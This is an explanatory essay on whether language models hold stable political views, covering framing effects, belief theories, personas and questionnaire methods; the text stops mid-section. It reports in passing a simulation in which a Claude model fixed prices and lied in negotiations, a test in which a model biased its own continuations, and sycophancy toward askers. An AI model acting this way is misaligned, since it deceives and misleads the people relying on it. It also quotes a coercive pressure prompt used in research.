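# Finding a language model's actual view on contested questions

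## Why one model gives several answers to the same question

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about politics, morals and disputed borders, and many of these questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about the answer. An answer to a contested question expresses a stance, which can be for, against or neutral. Researchers who try to establish a model's stance keep finding that it changes with how they ask.

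A model's answer to a policy question can change when a single term does. "Should undocumented migrants have access to public health care?" and "Should illegal immigrants have access to public health care?" concern the same policy and the same people. If a model supports access under one wording and opposes it under the other, anyone who sees only one answer will form a confident but unreliable idea of where the model stands. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives this pair as an example of the loaded terms swapped in a test of ten models. Among the models with downloadable weights, such swaps moved the answer across the neutral midpoint in 16.9% of pairs, although immigration was the topic on which vocabulary mattered least.

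The two terms are not exact synonyms. "Illegal" draws attention to a broken law, which a person might reasonably take into account, so different answers do not by themselves prove that the model is confused. They do leave it unclear what view the model has on access to health care, if it has one. One of the wordings may have shifted the model from a position it holds, or the wording alone may have determined each answer. A framing-invariant view is a stance that stays the same across wordings, askers, answer formats and languages. Framing here means the wording, premises and context of a question, and the asker is the person the prompt names, or the model infers, as the one asking. Whether models have such views is an open question.

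Human answers also vary. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes decades of survey research in which wording, question order and the interviewer all changed people's answers, and survey designers learned to give each half of a sample a different wording. The parallel with models is loose. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which models reacted to changes of wording that don't affect human answers. A researcher can also ask one model the same question a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, which no interviewer can do with a person.

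### How a chat model produces an answer

Developers begin by training a model on a very large amount of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point the model assigns every possible token a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. To predict well, the model has to learn what different kinds of writers tend to write. People who write "illegal immigrants" tend to differ in their politics from people who write "undocumented migrants", and their passages continue differently. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that political associations in the training data may be one source of the vocabulary effect, though their study design could not isolate it.

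At this stage a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. Next comes preference training, in which people compare candidate answers and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more probable. These later stages produce the Assistant persona, the default character in which a chat model speaks. They may also cause some of the variation in its answers by reinforcing sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer toward what the asker seems to believe or want. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, consider it plausible that preference training has this effect, because raters tend to prefer agreement.

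Companies also train models to discuss politics in a particular way. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding its model Claude for treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth. It also describes adding instructions on political neutrality to the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's words, in every Claude.ai conversation. Törnberg and Schimmel tested a Claude model, among others, without any system prompt, so their results could differ from what a Claude.ai user sees even if the weights are identical.

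The last step is a draw from a probability distribution. The model computes a score *z* for each possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40% at *T* = 1, it will agree in about sixty of a hundred fresh conversations. At *T* = 0.5 the split becomes roughly 69 to 31. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the model agrees every time, and an observer may mistake a narrow preference for a firm one. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the zero setting hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts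 the next one, so an early choice can commit a long answer to one side.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats each sampled conversation as comparable to one survey respondent, so a model looks more like a population than a person. In practice, chance often plays little part. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated multiple-choice questions at a temperature of 1, most combinations of question, model and asker produced the same letter every time. Random sampling also cannot explain answers that shift in a consistent direction when the wording changes.

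Some researchers look for the model's view in the long calculation that turns the prompt into probabilities. At each layer of this calculation, the model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. The list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, for instance from left-wing to right-wing. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from the activations. Steering means changing the activations along a direction while the model generates text, to see how the output changes. A successful probe indicates that the information is present in the activations, but researchers need an intervention such as steering to find out whether the answer depends on it.

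### Four things an "actual view" could mean

Some invented figures help to keep the possibilities apart. Suppose that a model rates access to public health care for the migrants in the example from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour), with 3 as neutral. When an asker who discloses nothing uses plain words, the model answers 4. In other contexts it answers as follows:

| Wording | Asker is a progressive | Asker is a conservative |
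|---|---|---|
| "undocumented migrants" | 4 | 2 |
| "illegal immigrants" | 3 | 1 |

The model's actual view could be its answer to the plainly worded question. By that standard, this model is mildly in favour. Most political tests of language models have worked this way, but they depend on the wording being neutral. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their baseline questions from national election surveys, as the closest available approximation to neutral wording. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that anyone can easily specify a neutral prompt, because a model may infer something about the asker from any phrasing. When they had models describe an asker who had given no identity, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

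Averaging over contexts avoids the search for a neutral prompt. The four figures in the table average 2.5, or mildly opposed, so the model's measured view has switched sides although its behaviour has not changed. The average also depends on how contexts are weighted, so the same model will score higher if most askers are progressive than if most are conservative. An average can also be an answer the model never gives, as when equal numbers of 1s and 5s average to a neutral 3. Messing estimates averages over all the prompts a researcher might have drawn, and requires every version of a prompt to measure the same thing, which is harder to achieve when prompts use loaded terms.

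Törnberg and Schimmel describe political bias as a response profile rather than a single number. The profile is the full pattern of a model's stances across contexts, which in the example means the whole table together with the plain answer. It preserves variation that an average would hide. This matters because, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out, two models with similar baselines could behave quite differently in use if one yields more to the user's framing. But a profile doesn't explain the variation. Lunardi and colleagues have argued that inconsistent answers across wordings may reflect a poor grasp of the concepts rather than a political leaning, and the same table would fit either explanation.

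The actual view could also be an internal state that causes the answers, since an explanation of them would have to come from inside the model. If researchers found a state that stayed the same while the answers ranged from 1 to 4, and if changing that state changed the answers, they would have some reason to say that the model has a view and expresses it selectively. The answers alone cannot establish this. There may not be exactly one such state, because different wordings might trigger different computations that share nothing that could be called a view.

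On some questions, the first three of these notions (the plain answer, the average and the profile) hardly differ. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 political issues to nine models in paraphrased, reversed and translated versions, some with arguments attached. Such a set of varied versions is called a consistency battery. All nine models answered that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified, and no method in the study changed any model's stance, so only the cause remains in doubt. Stances held steady in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and in the other 98 the result depends on which notion is used.

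### A simple model of an expressed stance

One equation is enough to organise most of the evidence:

**expressed stance = view + effect of wording + effect of asker + effect of language + effect of answer format + noise**

The wording term covers vocabulary and premises. The asker term covers whatever the model has inferred about the person asking, and the language term covers differences between, say, the Turkish and Greek versions of a question. Answer format has its own term because multiple-choice tests add influences that ordinary conversation lacks. *Probable but Not Valid* cites findings that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and that correcting for this moves the answers toward an even spread. Noise is the remaining variation between answers to identical prompts.

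Researchers observe only the sum of the view and the effects. If two prompts differ only in wording, subtracting one average answer from the other removes the view and leaves the difference between the two wording effects. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues build their main measure this way. But subtraction cannot recover the view. The four figures in the invented table fit a view of 2.5 with wording effects of plus or minus 0.5 and asker effects of plus or minus 1. They also fit a view of 4 with a penalty of 1 for "illegal immigrants" and a penalty of 2 for a conservative asker.

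We need a convention to choose between those two accounts. The view equals the plain answer if we set the effects of context to zero in some reference context, and the average answer if we make those effects cancel out across contexts. Neither convention shows whether any internal state corresponds to the term "view".

Researchers also differ in how they divide up the variation in a model's answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise as the spread over ten repeated runs, and sensitivity to the prompt as the spread over thirty versions that combine three tones with ten persona wordings. Because the sensitivity figure covers both tone and persona, a large value does not show which of them was responsible. Refusals are not counted in the variation. The paper leaves the noise figure undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, so that a model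 that always declines is not treated as perfectly stable.

The plus signs also imply that a conservative asker shifts the answer by the same amount whatever the wording, format or starting point. If the lowest figure in the table were 2 instead of 1, no pair of separate wording and asker effects would fit. Real results depart from simple addition. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that vocabulary had larger effects in multiple-choice answers for nine of ten models, while slanted premises had larger effects in free text for eight of ten. A bounded scale also prevents effects from simply adding, since an answer already at 5 cannot rise. Messing's more elaborate equation therefore includes interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another, though Messing still lists additivity among its formal assumptions. The short equation is most useful for keeping track of what influences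 an answer, and it does not imply that a model first forms a view and then adjusts it.

### Who needs an answer

Auditors of political bias need the distinction because rules now depend on it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires "ideological neutrality" of the language models that US agencies buy. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. To apply that exception, an auditor has to separate what the developer put in from what the prompt elicited. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, companies bidding for federal contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias. They have no agreed standard for measuring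 it, as Anthropic conceded in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

Developers have mostly set themselves a different goal. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic, and says a model's objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant". On border policy, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most charged conservative version opens with the claim that the country is being invaded. Because these questions call for different answers, OpenAI grades how the model replies, including whether it presents political opinions as its own or covers only one side. Anthropic's test likewise marks a model down for defending one position at length and giving the opposing one a single sentence.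 A model with a strong internal leaning could pass both tests if the leaning never showed in its replies.

Users face this problem directly when they ask a chatbot for help with voting. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from October 2026 in which 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. About half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. One voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. He described his voting habits and mentioned that he was "left" on immigration before the chatbot compared the Senate candidates' records on the issue. He also called it "a people pleaser". A user in his position sees only the advice given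 in response to his own wording and what he has said about himself, and can't compare it with what the chatbot would tell a different asker.

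## What would count as a model having a view

The voter who called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" could have meant that it hides its views or that it has none. To tell these apart, we need some idea of what a view is. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as, roughly, the attitude we have when we take something to be true. A stance on a contested question can involve more than belief. Someone who opposes a health policy may believe that it will raise costs and also care more about costs than about coverage. But theories of belief are the most developed accounts of what it takes to have a view, and they disagree about whether behaviour is enough.

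### Patterns of behaviour and inner states

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. A believer will typically assent to the claim when asked, show surprise if it turns out to be false, and rely on it when making plans. What happens inside the head matters only because it produces this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes labour unions tend to support Democrats, even if nobody knows what goes on inside his head.

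A standard objection to dispositionalism is that people can hold beliefs without showing them. A Muscovite who privately condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 had good reason to keep quiet. A dispositionalist can reply that he would have spoken up in a freer country, but must then say which conditions would reveal a belief. The same difficulty arises with a chat model whose developer has trained it to stay neutral on politics. If the model takes a side when given a certain instruction, researchers have to decide whether the instruction removed a restraint or supplied a new opinion.

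Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) counts feelings and inferences among the relevant dispositions, as well as outward behaviour. It also allows for "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say that a person has a belief or that they lack it. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) gives the example of someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. The invented model from the previous section, which rated migrants' access to health care anywhere from 1 to 4 depending on the wording and who asked, might be another such case. If so, there would be no further fact about whether it really supports access.

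Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) emphasises prediction. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and works out what it should do. If this predicts the system's behaviour well, the system has those beliefs and desires. For the invented model, "it supports access" predicts badly, because the model gave conservative askers a 1 or a 2. "It wants to agree with the asker" predicts better, so an interpretationist might credit the model with a desire to please and no view on health care. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Goldstein and Lederman have applied this approach to real chat models, attributing to each conversation a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals the prompt specifies.

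On a representational account, a believer must have an internal state that represents the content of the belief and is available for reasoning and planning. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, gives it no thought for days, and then mentions it to his daughter. The information he stored explains the remark. If the invented model supports access, then on this account the same internal state should lie behind its varying answers. Two models could also give identical answers even though one is withholding a view that the other lacks.

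Schwitzgebel rejects this approach, writing that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture" (quoted in Downes 2025). The dispute matters more for interpreting experiments than for choosing them, because a state that functioned as a belief would normally show somewhere in the model's behavior.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model for a practical reason. An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and offering a dollar if it turns out to be true. A model cannot receive the dollar, but researchers can read and change every number it computes, which nobody can do with a brain.

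Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Behaviour like this gives an observer much more evidence of a model's beliefs than an answer to a question does.

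The four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and each is a matter of degree. Accuracy means the state should mostly match the facts where the model ought to know them. Someone learning to interpret a foreign speaker starts with simple remarks, such as whether it is raining, before trying to interpret views on monetary policy. Similarly, a probe that reads a model's beliefs should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true. But high scores can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a kind of probe developed by Azaria and Mitchell, and it scored over 80% on common facts. When the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

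Coherence requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. A model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects, so that a probe for beliefs about where cities are also works for beliefs about which numbers are larger. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction separating true from false seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

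The use criterion requires an internal state to affect the model's output as a belief would. For example, a model might recommend taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher pushes its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using that state to decide.

Contested questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can test accuracy on them. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" from their test sets for this reason, although they would like to know what models think about them. A researcher could validate a probe on settled facts and then apply it to contested claims, but this assumes uniformity across the two kinds of claim. It also assumes that the probe detects truth and not another property that coincides with truth on settled facts, such as what most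 Westerners believe. Majority opinion can differ from the model's own view on contested questions, so a probe that passed every factual test might report the majority opinion instead.

A model's coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model should not accept both that it does and that it doesn't. Coherence alone is weak evidence of a view, because a model could recite a party's platform consistently without agreeing with it. Most political positions are also logically independent of one another. A person can support both health care for undocumented migrants and stricter border controls, for example. Tests of coherence therefore have to compare a model's response to a claim with its responses to paraphrases, negations and close consequences of that claim, or check whether its choices between many pairs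 of outcomes fit a single ranking.

The uniformity criterion still applies to the method of reading a stance, but not to the stance itself, since people can be left-wing on taxes and right-wing on crime. The use criterion carries over best, but its test has to change. Flipping a model's correct beliefs should make its performance worse, but on a contested question no answer counts as worse. The researcher can instead predict, before flipping a stance, which answers and choices should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.

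### Human opinions also move

Framing-invariance may be too strict a test, because many people would fail it. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when random answers would have produced 10. On the role of government in housing and electric power, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the link should have weakened over time. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on this issue and that the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

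Two different assumptions about how people answer can predict the same rate of agreement between interviews. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a share *s* of people always give the same one while the rest flip a coin. Two interviews then agree with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which is 65% if *s* is 30%. Now suppose instead that everyone leans to one side and picks that side with probability *p* each time. Two interviews then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is also 65% if *p* is about 77%. Both assumptions also predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer in three interviews, so agreement across three interviews doesn't show which is right. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 for something closer to the second assumption. He held that most people have fairly stable attitudes, which vague questions measure badly.

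It is easier to tell whether a model leans toward one answer than whether a person does, because researchers can run the same prompt many times and see whether the answers split 50–50 or 77–23. The split measures the model's lean only under that wording, so other wordings need their own tests.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains why wording should matter. Zaller argues that most people hold many, often conflicting, considerations, or reasons for leaning either way. A survey question brings some of these to mind, and the person answers with a rough average of them. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans would have admitted reporters from communist countries when that question came first, compared with 73% when they were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which presumably brought fairness to mind. Neither figure is the true level of support,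 but the answers are not random, because people can draw only on considerations they already have.

A model's sensitivity to wording could work similarly, with "illegal" making arguments about law more likely and "undocumented" making humanitarian ones more likely. The model would then have a stable stock of arguments, which a response profile would capture better than any single answer.

Instead of requiring a model to give the same answer to every version of a prompt, a fairer test would be whether its answer changes only when the new version supplies a reason to change it. The word "illegal" arguably supplies one. The order of the answer options does not, and neither does the asker's party, which has no bearing on whether the policy is right. If either of these changes a model's answer, there is less reason to say that the model has a view.

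### Whose view it would be

All of this assumes that the view belongs to one thing. In a chat model, it could belong to at least three: the network that computes the probabilities, the Assistant persona, or whichever character the model is playing at the time.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chat model is best understood as playing a part. In a game of twenty questions, one of their examples, a person who plays fairly settles on an object at the start, but a model may not have settled on anything. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A model's stance on a contested question could likewise start as a chance choice of words. The opinion would then belong only to the character the model is playing, as it would in fiction, and not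 to the network itself.

Marks and colleagues accept much of this but treat one character, the Assistant, as special. In their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and later training refines the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs to the network but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. Some evidence suggests that later training builds on existing characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) found directions for traits such as sycophancy within the first 0.22% of one model's initial training, and early directions could still steer the finished chat model. The paper studied four traits, none of them political.

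Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The network could be anything from an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes to something like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no goals. In one relevant experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice announcing that a coin flip would decide its next task, and had it continue the message from the point where the coin lands. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured the side assigned to the task it preferred, while the same network before the later training typically gave each side about 50%. The preference therefore affects text outside the Assistant's turns, but the experiment doesn't show whether it belongs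 to the network or the Assistant's traits are influencing other text.

The persona account also makes sycophancy harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that learns to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could do so by playing a character who lies, or by switching to a character who honestly doesn't know because their knowledge ends in 2020. Likewise, a model that gives conservative answers to a conservative user might be playing an Assistant that flatters or a different character that means what it says, and the answers would look the same in both cases.

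Training on stories that never mention the Assistant can also change its stances. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which human characters argue for prioritising either future generations or people alive today. When the characters with links to elite universities favoured future generations, 54.8% of the model's free-form answers did too. The figure was 27.5% when the stories assigned universities at random and 21.1% when the elite characters took the opposite side. The proposed explanation is that the Assistant takes on traits of characters it resembles. In a second test, where the model chose between charities, even the stories with randomly assigned universities raised future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%, so much of the shift on that test was unrelated to universities.

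Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these entities could count as a mind, and end with three candidates: the model as it runs in a single conversation, the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, and the set of mechanisms behind a persona, wherever that persona appears. They do not choose between them, but the choice affects what a test of framing-invariance can show, because such tests usually compare fresh conversations. If each conversation has a separate mind, a model that supports a policy in one and opposes it in another is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. The two answers conflict only if the same mind spans both conversations, as in the third proposal.

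### Where the default persona lies

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured how the default persona relates to other characters. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as an analyst or a ghost, with five versions of the instructions for each character. They averaged the activations over the replies that fitted each character, did the same for the default persona, and looked for the dimensions along which the characters differed most.

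The main dimension was very similar in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme characters, the default persona was 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine dimensions it was nearer the middle, 0.27 to 0.50 from the closer end. The characters closest to the default persona included the generalist in all three models, and the interpreter and the synthesizer in two. The zealot was among the most distant in two models.

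A persona like this might summarise both sides of a political dispute because that is typical of the character, not because it is suppressing an opinion. This is only a possibility, since Lu and colleagues did not measure political positions.

They also tracked the models through simulated conversations along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default persona's activations from the average of the other characters' activations. The models stayed near the default when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. One cause of the drift was users pressing a model to reflect on its own processes. Anyone who persistently questions a model about its own nature may therefore get answers from a different character.

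Beckmann and Butlin used the same axis to test what keeps a persona going. They took a conversation that had drawn the model Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant, and altered the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a transcript does not fully determine which character answers next. Whether a change of character also changes what a model represents as true is a separate question, and they cite evidence that ordinary role-play mostly does not change it.

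### Four tests

The accounts disagree about what a view is, but between them they suggest four tests.

| Test | Result that would favour a view | How a model without one could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The stance survives changes of wording, asker, format and language that supply no reason to change it | Training has fixed a stock answer |
| Coherence across related questions | Answers to paraphrases, negations and close consequences fit together | The model reproduces a party platform or majority opinion |
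| Effect on conduct | The stance predicts what the model does when nobody asks for its opinion | The task happens to reward the same choice |
| Internal cause | Changing an internal state moves the stance and related conduct as predicted, and little else | The state represents the asker's opinion, which the model then echoes |

The first three tests could satisfy a dispositionalist if they cover enough situations. A representationalist also needs the fourth, because stock answers and borrowed platforms can produce orderly behaviour too. No single test is sufficient on either account. For instance, all nine models that Alali and colleagues tested kept a consistent stance on the blockade of Qatar, which could reflect either a view or a stock answer. Testing whether that stance affected related judgments or choices would help to tell which.

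## Asking the model directly or indirectly

The easiest way to look for a model's stance is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Researchers can then compare its score with those of other models or human groups. Whether the score measures a view depends on how researchers obtain the answers, because most chat models will not take sides on politics unless the prompt pushes them to.

### How answers become a score

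The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two coordinates, one running from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The test's makers set the centre by choosing the propositions and weights, so a "left-wing" score means left of their centre. The review in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found at least 12 studies that had used the test on language models by February 2024.

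Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of real people. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option letter. For each question, they compared these probabilities with the spread of answers among all respondents and within 60 demographic groups.

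Their measure numbers the options in order from 1 to *N*. It then finds the Wasserstein distance (*WD*), the smallest average number of steps by which answers must move to turn one spread into the other:

alignment = 1 − *WD* / (*N* − 1), averaged over all questions

Suppose 60% of a group answer "a great deal", 25% "a fair amount", 10% "not too much" and 5% "not at all". If a model always answers "a great deal", the distance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.6 steps, and the alignment is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. If it always answers "not at all", the alignment is 0.2. A model scores 1 only if it gives each answer as often as the group does, so a model that always gives the group's most common answer can still score well below 1.

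One of the models Santurkar and colleagues tested, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. They describe the result as almost a caricature of liberal opinion.

### The left-of-centre finding

Questionnaire studies have usually placed chat models left of centre. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.721 for similarity to self-described liberals and 0.661 for similarity to the very conservative. The older davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.774 and 0.772. Text-davinci-003 therefore leaned toward liberals, although davinci was closer to them in absolute terms. "Left-leaning" here means closer to the left than to the right, and a left-leaning model may match neither well.

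OpenAI's feedback-trained models gave answers closest to those of groups that resembled the workers OpenAI had described hiring to rate answers, many of whom were young and university-educated. Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the raters caused the lean, since OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. The lean also varied by topic, and text-davinci-003's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

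Other tests gave similar results. Röttger and colleagues scored two models on the Political Compass, and both landed in the libertarian-left quadrant under every wording tested. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rozado tested 24 assistants on political questionnaires in 2024 and found the same lean.

All of those models are now several generations old. Nogueira and colleagues tested newer ones in Brazilian Portuguese and got more mixed results. When asked directly, seven of nine large models supported same-sex marriage or leaned that way. But Claude Opus 4.6 favoured decriminalising abortion and opposed a strict cap on public spending, while Grok 4.2 took the opposite position on both. Any model's score can also change depending on who seems to be asking, as the next section describes.

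### What forcing a choice does

Ten of the 12 studies in the 2024 review told the model to pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and options without this instruction. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and the fourth GPT model chose one only once. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, still didn't choose an option for about a quarter of the propositions.

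The researchers then read 100 of the replies that did not choose an option. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion. It nevertheless argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22, and refused outright in only six. A neutral or two-sided reply is a reasonable answer to a contested question, but the test cannot score it.

Adding pressure to the prompt affected models differently. The strongest prompt told the model to choose "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". The GPT-3.5 models usually complied with prompts of this kind, the GPT-4 models almost never did, and the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. A ranking based on forced answers therefore leaves out some models and represents others by answers they would not normally give.

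The forced answers were also unstable. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective" on the propositions, but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" them. Rewording moved GPT-3.5 by a similar distance, and both shifts were larger than the gap between the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both models stayed in the same quadrant throughout, so the results support a claim about their general direction but not their exact position.

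Röttger and colleagues also changed the format, asking the same two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in prose, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. If the models had been reconsidering each issue, some answers should have changed in that direction too. The one-way pattern suggests that multiple choice encouraged them to agree, or that writing essays encouraged them to disagree, whatever the topic.

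Reading probabilities instead of text also forces a choice among the listed options, though less visibly. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "As an AI" 98% of the time, "agree" 1.5% of the time and "disagree" 0.5% of the time. A researcher who keeps only the listed options and rescales them gets 75% agreement. That figure may reveal a faint lean, but it describes answers that a user would almost never see. Similarly, the refusal rates of 1–2% that Santurkar and colleagues found in some models count only the probability of a listed "refused" option and miss any reply outside the list.

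Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only when forced, that choice does not justify conclusions about the model. This is a good reason not to treat the forced answer as the model's normal behaviour. But the unforced answer is not necessarily a better guide to what the model would say without its training in neutrality, because the developer may have trained that answer directly.

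### What developers train models to say

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The journalist 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains the default. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular viewpoint, but it should not adopt one merely because the user seems likely to prefer it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new rules.

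An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec already had this default. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among that version's rules, along with a rule about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both were "user-level" rules, which a user's instructions can override. Anthropic's rewards for even-handed answers push Claude in a similar direction.

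A model that follows its developer's neutrality rules will give a neutral answer whether or not it has a lean. "I don't have personal opinions" is therefore weak evidence that the model has no lean and equally weak evidence that it is hiding one, because its developer would reward the sentence either way. Training might have hidden a lean, removed it, or produced an Assistant persona without one.

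The same rules also make some obvious workarounds uninformative. A model that will argue for any point on the spectrum will write a persuasive essay for or against a wealth tax on request, so the essay doesn't reveal the model's own stance. To learn that, researchers need a prompt that relaxes the model's default behaviour without telling it which side to take.

### Switching stance-taking on and off

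*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) measured how much a request's phrasing affects whether a model commits to a position. It gave eight models 104 items, ranging from policy claims and matters of taste to textbook science. Each item was phrased five ways, and each prompt began a new conversation. One phrasing asked what "mainstream academic or expert opinion" holds. Another addressed the model as an agent with its own views and asked for its "personal position". A third asked for its "take", a fourth asked it to map the range of existing opinions, and a fifth said that the user found the answer clear-cut and invited the model to agree or disagree.

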